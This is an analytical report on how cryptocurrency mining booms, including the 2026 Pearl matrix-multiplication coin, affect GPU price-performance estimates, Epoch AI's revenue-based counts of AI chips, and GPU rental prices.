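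The mark-up was probably that small because AI Impacts always used the price of one of the cheapest cards available, so if miners bid up one model, another could replace it in the series. Ethereum miners also paid for memory speed, and the card with the fastest memory for its price did not always have the most FLOP/s for its price. The series therefore tracks the prices available to a buyer who was willing to switch cards. A laboratory that needed one particular card would have faced a much larger price rise.

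The study is unclear about which years the earlier fit covers. The text and the results table give 2011 as its first year, but a footnote labels the calculation "Exponential trendline from 2015 to 2016". If the footnote is right, the 16-year figure is based on two years of prices and the comparison is much weaker.

The half-precision comparison rests on two years, 2015 and 2016, and its numbers contradict each other. AI Impacts wrote that prices fell by around 14% a year before the boom and that this would give a tenfold fall in about eight years. At 14% a year, a tenfold fall would take about 15 years, and eight years would require a fall of 25% a year. The footnote only refers to a spreadsheet, and the version that AI Impacts updated in June 2020 contains the same mismatch. The results table also gives eight years, so the 14% is more likely to be the error, but the text alone is not enough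 to be sure.

The two numbers lead to opposite conclusions. From 2015 to early 2020, half-precision prices fell 21% a year. If they had been falling 25% a year before the boom, the decline slowed, as it would if miners had pushed prices up. If they had been falling 14% a year, the decline sped up, which a mining boom in the later data would not explain.

Even if eight years is correct, the boom cannot account for most of the change from eight to ten. The full half-precision series covers five years, and the middle of the boom comes only about three months after the middle of the series. By the formula above, a 50% mark-up from early 2017 to mid-2018 would lengthen an eight-year tenfold time to only 8.4 years, and a mark-up lasting until the end of 2018 would lengthen it to a little over nine. Progress may really have slowed, or the two-year fit may be inaccurate.

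A two-year fit is very sensitive to small disturbances. If prices were 10% above trend for the last three months of 2016, the estimated time for prices to fall tenfold would rise from eight years to nine. The same disturbance at the end of a nine-year series would raise an estimate of 16.5 years to only 16.7. Nvidia's chips also first supported half precision directly in 2016, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, so prices in those two years may reflect the arrival of a new feature more than steady progress.

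The half-precision trends that AI Impacts described as similar differ a lot over ten years. If computing per dollar grows tenfold every eight years, it rises 18-fold in a decade, compared with tenfold if that growth takes ten years. The study had no pre-boom figure for fused multiply-adds, the measure closest to AI work.

The choice of price data affected the estimated trend more than the mining boom did. AI Impacts also had 319,147 prices from comparison sites for 2013–2018, taken from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle. It distrusted them because some were clearly wrong, including 2014 prices for a card released in 2016. Using the Kaggle prices alone, the price of single-precision computing fell tenfold in about 12 years, compared with 17 years using Passmark's. Because the Kaggle data end in 2018, mining should have made the decline look slower, but it was faster than in the Passmark data.

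### Epoch AI's estimate from 470 GPUs

In 2022 Epoch AI published a trend about twice as fast as AI Impacts'. It merged a list of 223 GPUs from the Median Group, another research organisation, with a list of 413 from Sun and colleagues, then removed duplicates and cards from before 2006. This left 470 models released between 2006 and 2021. In a regression on all of them, single-precision FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). That is a tenfold improvement every 8.2 years, compared with AI Impacts' estimate of 17 years.

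Epoch gave each GPU model a single price but did not state whether it was a release price or a street price, and the underlying papers do not settle this. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) took its specifications from TechPowerUp, WikiChip and chip makers' websites and did not discuss prices. AI Impacts drew its release-price data largely from TechPowerUp and Wikipedia, so many of Epoch's prices are probably release prices too.

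The distinction would have made little difference to Epoch's result. Epoch's data end in 2021, during the second boom, where an error would most affect the trend. If the 470 releases were spread evenly over the 16 years and every card released in 2021 were entered at twice its proper price, the doubling time would rise from 2.46 years to about 2.6, which is still inside Epoch's confidence interval. A long series with one price per card is hard to distort, because miners can affect only the cards released during a boom.

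Mining therefore cannot explain why Epoch and AI Impacts disagree, since AI Impacts' street prices gave a slow trend even before 2017. The two studies mainly differ in which cards they followed. Epoch fitted a line through every model by release date, while AI Impacts followed the cheapest computing on sale. When Epoch kept only the model with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes 9.8 years, which is closer to the 12.5 years AI Impacts found from the cheapest release prices.

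Epoch's comparison understates the disagreement. It lists AI Impacts' single-precision result as a tenfold improvement every 14.7 years, but AI Impacts' final estimate was 17 years.

### Newer estimates for AI chips

Later studies shifted from graphics cards in general to the chips that AI developers buy. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) used inflation-adjusted release prices, spread over an assumed two-year life. For chips that people could only rent, such as Google's, it used Google Cloud's rental prices from July 2023 and assumed a 40% profit margin. By this method, price-performance doubled every 2.1 years for AI chips and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

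Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, also for Epoch AI, estimated that performance per dollar improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every 2.6 years. For this estimate, Epoch AI divided the release price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the price of each GPU includes its share of the server and the connections between chips.

Epoch AI's newest series divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, so chips that buyers spent more on count for more. It covers 24 chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending.

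The prices in this series date from around the time each chip began to ship in volume. Most AI chips have no official list price, so Epoch used reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders to estimate what buyers paid. Only the H100's dollar price changes over time, falling from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. A mining boom among gaming cards would not appear in the series.

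Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, another widely available series, covers only GPUs that developers used to train major AI models or that makers designed for machine learning. It uses launch prices (Our World in Data, 2025), adjusts them for inflation, and leaves out electricity and other running costs. It is not independent evidence, because the data come from Epoch AI's hardware database, which now holds more than 180 chips. Epoch AI fills in the release prices from news coverage and price archives.

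Del Sozzo and colleagues compiled their own data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. For the fastest chip of each year, release prices rose 22.7% a year, not adjusted for inflation, while half-precision speed rose 68.7%, which implies about 37% more FLOP/s per dollar each year. Memory capacity per dollar rose only 5.8% a year, so the trend is much slower for AI work limited by memory capacity rather than arithmetic speed. They also found it hard to get reliable release prices.

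The table compares the main estimates. The doubling times for AI Impacts and Del Sozzo and colleagues are conversions of their published rates.

| Estimate | Chips | Price | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2011–2020 | Cheapest cards on sale | Street | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts, 2007–2020 | Cheapest cards at launch | Release | 3.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 470 GPUs | One per card, type not stated | 2.5 years |
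| Epoch AI, 2010–2023 | AI chips | Release, or cloud rental | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Fastest Nvidia data-centre chip each year | Release | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Around launch | 1.7 years |

The rows use different measures of computing, so the improvement from 5.1 years to 1.7 does not show that computing became cheaper faster once miners left. The first four rows measure single-precision speed and the fifth measures half precision. The newest series counts bit-operations, which multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, so it includes the low-precision arithmetic at which AI chips excel. The number format can change which card looks best. In Epoch's 2023 study, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX offered the most single-precision computing per dollar, but with 4-bit numbers Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered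 about ten times as much per dollar as the AMD card.

### What launch prices miss

Using launch prices keeps the effects of mining out of the price-performance trend, but it also leaves out shortages that buyers face. In the summer of 2021, an RTX 3080 resold for 2.4 times its release price, an increase that a launch-price series doesn't show. At the rate Epoch estimated in 2022, price-performance takes about three years to improve by that much, so a laboratory that paid the resale price got roughly the value for money that the trend would have predicted for 2018.

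Launch prices also don't reflect the cheap used cards that miners sell after a boom. Anyone training small models on gaming cards can benefit from these, but large developers need data-centre chips, which few miners own.

For those chips, the price a large buyer pays may differ from any published price. Epoch's 2023 study noted that buyers of large clusters often negotiate in private, and AI Impacts did not know whether its shop prices resembled what companies paid for bulk orders. Epoch's newest series uses one representative price for each chip, but actual prices vary with the customer, the quantity and the date, and are particularly uncertain in countries where export rules restrict sales. For chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, Epoch counts what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

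The newest series is also short enough for a late price rise to noticeably change its growth rate. If buyers had paid 20% more than Epoch assumed in the second half of 2025, the formula for a temporary mark-up gives growth of about 42% a year instead of 49%. Epoch would not have recorded such a premium for most chips, because it keeps their prices fixed after launch.

AI buyers have now pushed up GPU prices as miners once did, with RTX 5090s selling for at least twice their release price, according to the reports from autumn 2026. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated on 18 November 2026. Someone estimating an AI project's cost next year should use current street or contract prices, whether miners or AI companies have raised them. For a forecast of 2035, launch prices are the better basis if the shortage is temporary,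 as the mining booms were. If AI demand keeps exceeding supply for years, launch prices will overstate how much computing developers can afford.

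## Counting the AI chips in use

Chip prices also go into estimates of how much AI computing capacity exists. Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they have sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the chip makers' revenue and the prices buyers probably paid. Miners could distort this estimate by adding to that revenue, or by running some of the chips that analysts assume are doing AI work.

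### From revenue to a number of chips

For Nvidia, the largest maker, Epoch AI starts with Data Center revenue and subtracts networking revenue, leaving what Nvidia calls Compute. Epoch assumes that 95% to 99% of Compute revenue comes from hardware, because software and cloud services bring in little. It then splits the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers told investors each quarter, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price.

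In fiscal 2025 (February 2024 to January 2025), for example, Nvidia's Data Center revenue was $115.3 billion, of which Compute was $102.3 billion. If 97% of Compute revenue came from hardware, that leaves $99.2 billion to divide among the chips. The table uses the middle of Epoch's price range for each chip.

| Chips | Revenue | Average price | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
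| H100 and H200 (the Hopper generation) | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 2.67 million |
| H20 (a slower Hopper chip for China) | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell (the next generation) | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 0.75 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | – | 4.03 million | 3.58 million |

The Blackwell revenue is for the quarter to January 2025, when those chips first sold in volume. Epoch AI estimates the H20's share at 13%, and the H100 and H200 make up the rest. The result for the H100 and H200 agrees with Epoch AI's figure of about 2.7 million Hopper sales in 2024.

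The last column converts the chips into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the number of chips. A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's most common server counts as about 2.5 H100s. The H20 counts as about 0.15 because Nvidia slowed it to comply with American export rules.

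Other makers disclose less. Epoch estimates what Google spends on its own AI chips, called TPUs, from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and divides that spending by a modelled price to get the number of chips. For Amazon's Trainium chips it relies mainly on a total Amazon announced, and for Huawei's chips on outside analysts.

### The check against Nvidia's own totals

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too low. Its combined total was only 2% below Nvidia's. Epoch may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, or assumed too high a price for Blackwell.

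The Hopper comparison is a weaker test of Epoch AI's method than it looks, because Nvidia's count helped set Epoch's estimate. In January 2026 Epoch fixed a programming error that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. The correction pushed its Hopper count above Nvidia's, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, and the count ended up almost where it had been. The Blackwell gap better shows how far off the method can be.

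### The latest total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch published the data on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The total was already slightly out of date when published, because the Nvidia revenue figures ended in October 2025.

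Later estimates are higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and, like Epoch, found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* page gave a total of 20.2 million on 31 March 2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the total would have passed 25 million by the end of June. Sales have continued to rise, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

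These totals include chips that are not yet running, because Epoch counts a chip when the maker delivers it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates how much computing each leading AI developer uses, assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and use. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year and chips take one quarter to install, about a fifth of all chips delivered so far are not yet running. In March 2026 that would have been about 4 million H100-equivalents.

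### How the method keeps miners out

Estimating chip numbers from Nvidia's data-centre revenue excludes most of miners' spending, because Nvidia reported gaming and mining cards in other categories. Epoch also starts its Nvidia count in 2022, by which time sales of mining cards had almost stopped. It chose that year for other reasons: information about older sales is scarcer, and sales have grown so fast that the last two years' chips make up most of the total.

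The count still overlaps with the second mining wave, because Ethereum paid miners until September 2022 and Epoch treats every data-centre chip sold that year as an AI chip. Nvidia's Compute revenue from February 2022 to January 2023 was $11.3 billion, equivalent to roughly 0.9 million A100s at about $12,200 each. An A100 performs about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these chips add up to about 0.3 million H100-equivalents. Even if miners had bought all of them, the error would be only 2% of the January 2026 total. Few miners would have bought an A100, because it took too long to pay for itself.

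Epoch's total covers the chips that exist now, so mining in 2022 affects it only if the chips used then are still mining. An A100 that mined Ethereum and later moved to AI work belongs in the count. Pearl has given miners a reason to use AI chips again. Basu estimates that its network had 320,000 GPUs in late May, but most were gaming cards, which Epoch doesn't count. Even if each were as fast as an H100, together they would equal less than 2% of Epoch's March total.

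### AI work on gaming cards

The rule that excludes miners also excludes people who use gaming cards for AI. Epoch AI acknowledges that some AI practitioners do this but does not adjust for it.

By a rough calculation, the gaming cards missing from the count could amount to 4% or 5% of the computing power Nvidia sold for AI. Nvidia's gaming revenue was $3.7 billion in the quarter to January 2026. If AI users bought a quarter of that, they spent about $0.9 billion. The laboratory that trained the Puro-2B model on RTX 5090s estimated that they gave 2.7 times as much computing power per dollar as the H200. At that ratio, AI users' gaming cards would provide as much computing power as about $2.5 billion of H200s, or nearly 100,000 chips at Epoch's 2025 price. Nvidia's Compute revenue averaged $37 billion a quarter in the preceding three quarters, enough for more than 2 million H100-equivalents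 at Blackwell prices.

The quarter share is only an assumption, and the 2.7 figure depends on what the laboratory paid. Even so, for recent years the AI work the count misses is probably larger than the mining it includes.

Other omissions are smaller. Epoch treats sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, as zero, which slightly inflates its H100 count. It has no figures for Google's chips before 2023 or for the other makers before 2024, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired.

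### Mining error and the method's other errors

Most of Epoch's 90% ranges for individual chips span about a factor of two. The price assumption alone can change the count considerably. In the fiscal 2025 example, Epoch puts Hopper prices between $25,000 and $32,000, so the same revenue could represent 3.0 million chips at the low price or 2.4 million at the high one.

Epoch's own corrections have also been large. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%. In March it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking Amazon's disclosures into account. In April it found that its separate estimate of who owns the world's AI chips had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, inflating the total by about 5%. The table gives these errors in the same unit as the worst case for mining.

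| Possible error | Size, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Every Nvidia data-centre chip sold from February 2022 to January 2023 was mining | 0.3 million |
| Difference between high and low Hopper prices, fiscal 2025 only | 0.7 million |
| Cut in the Trainium2 estimate | 0.7 million |
| Oracle's chips counted twice in the ownership total | 1 million |
| Blackwell chips missing compared with Nvidia's figure | 1.2 million |
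| Chips delivered but not yet running, March 2026 | about 4 million |

The choice of unit can matter even more. Li also measured how many AI agents' requests the world's chips could handle at once, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Li's findings, Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of this capacity but only half of the peak speed. In a test with one real model, Nvidia's newest Blackwell system reached about half the speed Epoch had calculated for it.

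### Running AI on a mining card

Some of Nvidia's mining cards have been used for AI work. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, tested the most powerful of them, the CMP 170HX. This cut-down version of the A100 has 70 main processing blocks switched on, compared with the A100's 108, but its memory is almost as fast, at 1,493 gigabytes per second compared with 1,555. Nvidia kept the memory fast for mining but restricted much of the card's arithmetic.

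The main restriction affects the fused multiply-add instruction. The card should perform 12.6 trillion single-precision operations per second, but Xing measured only 0.39 trillion, about 1/32 of that. When Xing recompiled the test programs to do the multiplication and addition as separate steps, the speed rose to about 6.2 trillion, almost 16 times as fast. Double-precision speed, which matters for many scientific simulations, stayed at about 0.2 trillion operations per second out of a possible 6.3 trillion, and Xing found no way to increase it.

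Half precision, the format most useful for AI, seemed to be unrestricted. Two benchmark programs came close to the theoretical maximum of 50 trillion operations per second. PyTorch reached only about 6.3 trillion, and Xing judged that rewriting it to use the card properly would be very difficult.

Xing then ran a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to fit in the card's 8 gigabytes of memory. Xing compared the results with an A100's measured speed, scaled down in proportion to the mining card's processing blocks or memory speed. Reading a prompt depends mainly on arithmetic speed, and the card reached only 14% to 45% of the scaled-down A100 speed, even without fused multiply-adds. Xing thinks this is probably because the A100's matrix multiplication circuits do not work on the mining card. Writing a reply depends more on memory speed, and the card reached 39% to 78% on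 that task. In half of the number formats tested, it also wrote at least as much text per watt as estimated for an A100.

These results come from one card and one small model. The card's 8 gigabytes of memory are a severe limit, because a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. Splitting the model across several cards would be slow, since each card can exchange only about one gigabyte per second with the rest of the computer.

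Mining cards are also too few to affect a world total much. Xing divided Nvidia's disclosed fiscal 2022 mining-card revenue by 2021 market prices, using three guesses about which models sold best, and estimated that Nvidia sold 463,000 to 640,000 cards. Nvidia received less than the market price, so the true number was probably higher. But even if all 640,000 had been CMP 170HXs with no restrictions, they would have equalled about 130,000 H100s, less than 1% of the January 2026 total.

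### Used gaming cards and former miners

Ordinary gaming cards kept their full AI speed after mining. The Lite Hash Rate limit slowed only mining, so a used RTX 3080 could run neural networks as fast as a new one. Ethereum's hash rate of 747 TH/s in November 2021 was equivalent to about 7.9 million RTX 3080s, each with about an eighth of an H100's 8-bit speed. A network made up entirely of these cards would have matched nearly a million H100s, but some of the hash rate came from ASICs and from old AMD cards that are poor at AI work. If a tenth of this capacity had passed to AI users after Ethereum's switch to proof of stake, it would have added less than 1% to the January 2026 total. The actual proportion is unknown.

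Electricity use and the speed of data exchange between chips limit the reuse of old chips for AI. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a 128-GPU cluster from second-hand V100s, the data-centre chips that preceded the A100, and ran language models on it for a year. The cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024, roughly the price of one new H100. The old chips used much more electricity for each word they produced, so the savings lasted only where power was cheap. The system also needed about 3 gigabytes per second between chips, roughly three times what a CMP 170HX mining card can exchange. Epoch's count leaves out most V100s, even those still doing AI work, because they reached their first owners before 2022.

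Mining companies have also moved into AI, and CoreWeave is the best-known example. It began in 2017 as an Ethereum miner called Atlantic Crypto, then moved into cloud computing and changed its name in 2019. It was still mining ether on the side in 2021, but Ethereum's switch away from mining ended that income. By 2026 CoreWeave was one of OpenAI's three main suppliers of computing power, alongside Microsoft and Oracle, and had begun to supply Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

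CoreWeave's move from cryptocurrency mining to AI distorts the count little. Epoch includes the data-centre chips CoreWeave has bought since 2022, which are now used for AI even if some were first used for mining. It excludes any gaming cards left from CoreWeave's mining days, even if they now serve AI customers. Bitcoin miners that have moved into AI contribute buildings and power connections, but no chips usable for AI.

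### Applying the method to 2017–2021

Epoch's method would have measured AI computing less accurately during the first two mining waves, because gaming cards did more of the AI work. The student in the fast.ai thread, for example, trained neural networks on a friend's GTX 1080 Ti mining cards. A count based on data-centre revenue would have missed that work and similar projects.

This would also have distorted the growth rate. Suppose gaming cards supplied half of all AI computing in 2017 and a tenth in 2021. A count of data-centre chips would have covered 50% of the total in 2017 and 90% in 2021, so it would have overstated growth over the four years by a factor of 1.8, or about 16% a year. Developers' move from gaming cards to data-centre chips would have looked like new computing capacity.

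Adding all gaming cards to the count would have caused a much larger error. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2022 was $10.6 billion. If three-quarters of that was for computing, as in the following year, that share would have paid for about 650,000 A100s, or 0.2 million H100-equivalents. Ethereum's network then had the arithmetic speed of nearly a million H100s, more than four times that amount. Gamers owned many more cards, most of which never did any AI work.

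Estimates of what miners bought in the 2017–18 boom differ by a factor of more than three, so subtracting their purchases afterwards would not give a reliable count of AI chips. For those years, it would be better to count data-centre chips and add a separate estimate for AI work on gaming cards, perhaps based on the hardware researchers named in their papers. That estimate would be rough, but mining would not affect it.

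## The Pearl cryptocurrency and GPU rental prices in 2026

Miners of Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched on 27 April 2026, multiply matrices, as AI models do. In 2017 and 2021, miners used the same chips as AI developers, but for a different calculation. Most of Pearl's early miners rented their GPUs by the hour, so mining demand should show up first in rental prices.

### How Pearl's mining works

A miner starts with two matrices, A and B, filled with whole numbers between −64 and 64. The miner may choose any numbers in that range. Basu describes what the mining program does next, which amounts to four steps:

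1. It computes a hash of A and B, so that the miner can no longer change them.
2. It uses that hash to generate two matrices of noise, E and F, and adds them to A and B.
3. It multiplies A + E by B + F, working through the result in small blocks called tiles.
4. It scrambles the tiles into another hash. If this hash falls below the network's threshold, the miner has found a block.

Without the noise, a miner could cheat by filling both matrices with zeros and skipping the multiplication. The miner cannot pick matrices that cancel out the noise, because the noise depends on the hash of A and B.

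The noise also changes the answer, but someone running an AI model can recover the right one:

(A + E)(B + F) = AB + AF + E(B + F)

The AI model needs AB. E and F have low rank, so each is the product of two much thinner matrices, and computing the two extra terms takes far fewer multiplications than computing AB. Komargodski and Weinstein therefore describe the extra work as negligible. A miner who doesn't need AB can skip the correction.

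Other computers on the network check the winner's proof by recomputing a tile, confirming that it came from the matrices the miner committed to, and comparing the final hash with the threshold. They do not check where the matrices came from. Komargodski and Weinstein designed the check this way because they wanted anyone to be able to join the network without permission.

### The case for Pearl

The founders call their scheme "2-for-1" because the coins would reduce the cost of a company's AI work. They argue that the scheme would nearly eliminate the energy waste of Bitcoin mining.

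On 15 May, Together AI (2026) announced a first product based on this idea, a 31-billion-parameter language model called Gemma-4-31B-it-pearl. The company offers it at a discount of more than 25% and expects the future value of the coins to cover the difference. It plans to lower the price further if the coin's value rises, and eventually to let customers collect some of the coins. Omri Weinstein, who runs Pearl Research Labs and co-wrote the founders' paper, said in the announcement that GPUs doing AI work would produce the coin "at no additional cost".

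That claim applies to a GPU that already has AI work to do. For a miner without AI customers, running a model is extra work, which Basu estimates would slow mining by 10% to 30%. Many miners' cards also have too little memory for Together AI's model. The model needs about 31 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and an RTX 3090 has 24 gigabytes.

### What Basu found in the mining software

Basu studied AlphaPool, a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the coins. At the end of May it supplied 5.08 of the network's 24 EH/s. Basu used machine speed to guess the GPU in each of 8,012 machines belonging to the pool's 15 most active miners. About 61% were no faster than an RTX 3090 or an A100, and fewer than 4% were as fast as an H100.

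Basu then examined alpha-miner, the most widely used mining program. It contained 4,803 pieces of text related to matrix mining and none from the common AI software libraries. On rented cards, it kept the processors 95% to 100% busy but used only 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of memory. Basu estimated that a language model working with matrices of the same size would use 16 to 40 gigabytes. Basu also wrote a mining program that used only random matrices, and AlphaPool accepted 44 results from it.

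This is strong evidence about alpha-miner and weaker evidence about the whole network. Basu watched the program only on rented cards, not on the 8,012 machines, and acknowledges that programmers can remove or disguise such text. The speeds in Basu's table of those machines add up to at most about 1.5 EH/s, or 6% of the network, unless a few machines in the fastest category were far faster than the rest. Basu and Tom's Hardware's *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* both give a figure of 21% of the network's hash rate alongside the 8,012 machines, but that is the whole pool's share.

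The sample also leaves out the miners most likely to have AI customers. According to Philpot, Pearl Research Labs runs its own pool, which charges a 20% fee and accepts only H100 and H200 cards. Basu's conclusion that the network produced "zero useful AI computation" therefore goes beyond the data.

Others who have looked at Pearl agree that nearly all of its mining was useless to AI users. Philpot, of the mining company Luxor, wrote in June that the overwhelming majority of miners were doing work that nobody had requested or paid for. *Pearl 區塊鏈整合 AI 推論 挖礦獎勵透過 PoUW 模式提供算力* (方, 2026) reports that most of the computing power was still going to unpaid work in late September.

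Stricter checks would not easily fix this. Numbers from an AI model tend to cluster around zero, while alpha-miner's random numbers spread evenly across the range. Basu measured the difference using kurtosis, which is higher when a few values lie far from the rest, and found 1.79 for the random matrices and 3.33 for simulated model weights. But a miner can draw random numbers from a bell curve instead, with almost no extra computation, and Basu's attempt at this had a kurtosis of 2.97. Stricter checks could reject the crudest fakes, but they would still not show whether anyone wanted the result.

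### Whether to count this work as AI compute

Whether mining distorts a measure depends on what the measure is for. A measure of AI computing capacity should include GPUs whatever their current use, as Epoch AI's chip count does, because their owners can quickly switch them to AI work. A measure of AI use or demand should exclude mining that multiplies random matrices, even though AI relies on the same arithmetic.

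The best test for measures of AI use is whether somebody wanted the output for its own sake. Together AI's service meets this test, but Alpha-miner's output does not. The coins make the service cheaper, so some customers might not have bought it at full price. Their use of AI is still real, but an estimate of demand without the subsidy should allow for the discount.

Basu dismisses Together AI's service as "financial arbitrage", arguing that the company's own GPUs answer customers separately from the mining network and the coins only help pay for the service. Together AI says the same multiplications produce both the coins and the answers. Customers get real answers either way, but if Together AI is right, some of Pearl's hash rate comes from GPUs doing paid AI work, and subtracting the whole network from a measure of AI use would remove that work too.

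Pearl permits useful work but doesn't require it, so the useful share of its mining can change without the hash rate changing. Its developers are trying to make AI work easier to combine with mining. According to 方, on 14 September they presented a version of the puzzle that uses FP8, an 8-bit number format common in AI, and expected it to roughly double mining speed on compatible hardware. Lord of Pearls' *PEARL's MoE Hard Fork Explained* (2026), from a site that promotes the coin, describes another upgrade, for models that activate only a few of their parts for each word. In Blockworks' November podcast episode *Pearl Debate*, the hosts were still debating whether Pearl did real AI work, and titled one segment "Everything Hinges on the FP8 Upgrade".

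### What mining paid on each card

A renter breaks even when the coins earned in an hour are worth the hourly rent. Basu calculated this for four cards, using rents near the cheapest on the marketplace Vast.ai at the end of May and a coin price of $0.76. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with figures for 3 June from Kryptex (2026), a mining pool. The coin's price was the same, but the network paid out about 29% fewer coins per unit of hash rate.

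| Card | Rent per hour | Coins per hour | Break-even coin price | Return, Basu | Return, 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $0.10 | 0.22 | $0.46 | +67% | +18% |
| RTX 3090 | $0.20 | 0.26 | $0.77 | −1% | −30% |
| RTX 4090 | $0.55 | 0.88 | $0.63 | +22% | −14% |
| H100 | $1.50 | 2.15 | $0.70 | +9% | −23% |

The two calculations differ mainly because of how fast blocks were arriving. Pearl's target is one block every 194 seconds. Basu assumed 800 blocks a day, or one every 108 seconds, and Kryptex recorded one every 136 seconds. Miners were joining faster than the network raised its difficulty, so the network issued coins ahead of schedule. If blocks had arrived on schedule on 3 June, each card would have earned about half of what Basu calculated. The profits in Basu's table therefore could not have lasted, even if the coin's price had held.

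Basu's own mining earned much less than the table's 0.26 coins per card-hour. Renting several RTX 3090s for about eight hours cost $5.70 and earned 1.2477 coins, worth $0.95 at $0.76 each. At the rents Basu reports, $5.70 paid for 20 to 34 card-hours, so each card earned roughly 0.04 to 0.06 coins an hour. The pool may not yet have paid for all the work, since it bases payments on miners' recent contributions.

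For the same card, the paper also gives a return of −72% at an assumed coin price of $0.21 and −1% at $0.76. Pearl's price had risen from $0.30 to $1.70 and fallen to $0.61 in the last ten days of May, so the profitability of mining could change sharply within a week.

### How much mining raised cheap rents

Basu estimated mining's effect on rents with a difference-in-differences comparison of two groups of GPUs on Vast.ai. Rents for cheap cards, such as the RTX 3070 and the RTX A4000, rose 38%, and the share in use rose from 57% to 94%. Rents for H100s and H200s, which Basu thought miners used less, rose about 15%. Basu assumed that growing AI demand would have raised both groups' rents by the same 15%, and attributed the other 23 percentage points of the cheap cards' increase to Pearl.

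The assumption can fail in two ways. Suppose mining also raised data-centre rents, by x points, and AI demand alone would have raised cheap rents by d points more than data-centre rents. Mining's effect on cheap rents is then

23 + x − d

points. Basu's estimate is right only if x and d are both zero or happen to cancel out.

Miners also used the data-centre GPUs in the comparison group, so mining probably raised rents for those GPUs too. Basu's introduction calls expensive data-centre GPUs unprofitable to mine with, based on a 22-minute test of one AMD chip. But the paper's table shows the H100 making a 9% profit, and 249 machines in the sample ran at about an H100's speed. If mining caused the entire 15% rise in data-centre rents, it raised rents for cheap cards by the full 38 points.

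But x was probably much smaller than 15. Mining with an H100 was profitable only at the lowest rents. The median H100 on Vast.ai cost $4.18 an hour on 31 May, while mining with it earned $1.63 at a coin price of $0.76. Even at the coin's May peak of $1.70, it would have earned only $3.66. An RTX 3090 would have earned $0.44 at that peak, more than its median rent of $0.34, so miners had much more reason to rent the cheap cards.

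The size of d is harder to judge. RTX 3090 rents were flat for the six months before May while H100 rents rose fast, which suggests that AI demand was pushing up data-centre rents more. In that case d is negative and mining's effect was larger than 23 points. But AI users priced out of data-centre chips may have been moving to cheap cards, using up the spare ones before rents reacted. Once a marketplace runs out of spare cards, even a small rise in demand can push rents up sharply. Some of the jump in May could therefore have come from AI demand that had been building for months, which would make d positive.

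A mistake in the paper makes this second possibility more plausible. Basu dates Pearl's launch to about March 2026 and credits it with raising the share of RTX 3090s in use from 57% to 77%, but the network only went live on 27 April. Any increase before then had another cause, most likely AI users.

The same mistake affects the 38% figure. Basu's introduction places the rise in the two weeks after alpha-miner's public release, but the table behind it compares rents before and after the supposed launch in March. For the RTX 3090, the table shows a rise of 31%, while the text gives 90% for the two weeks after the release. The comparison group is also small, with only ten H100s of the main type on offer on 31 May.

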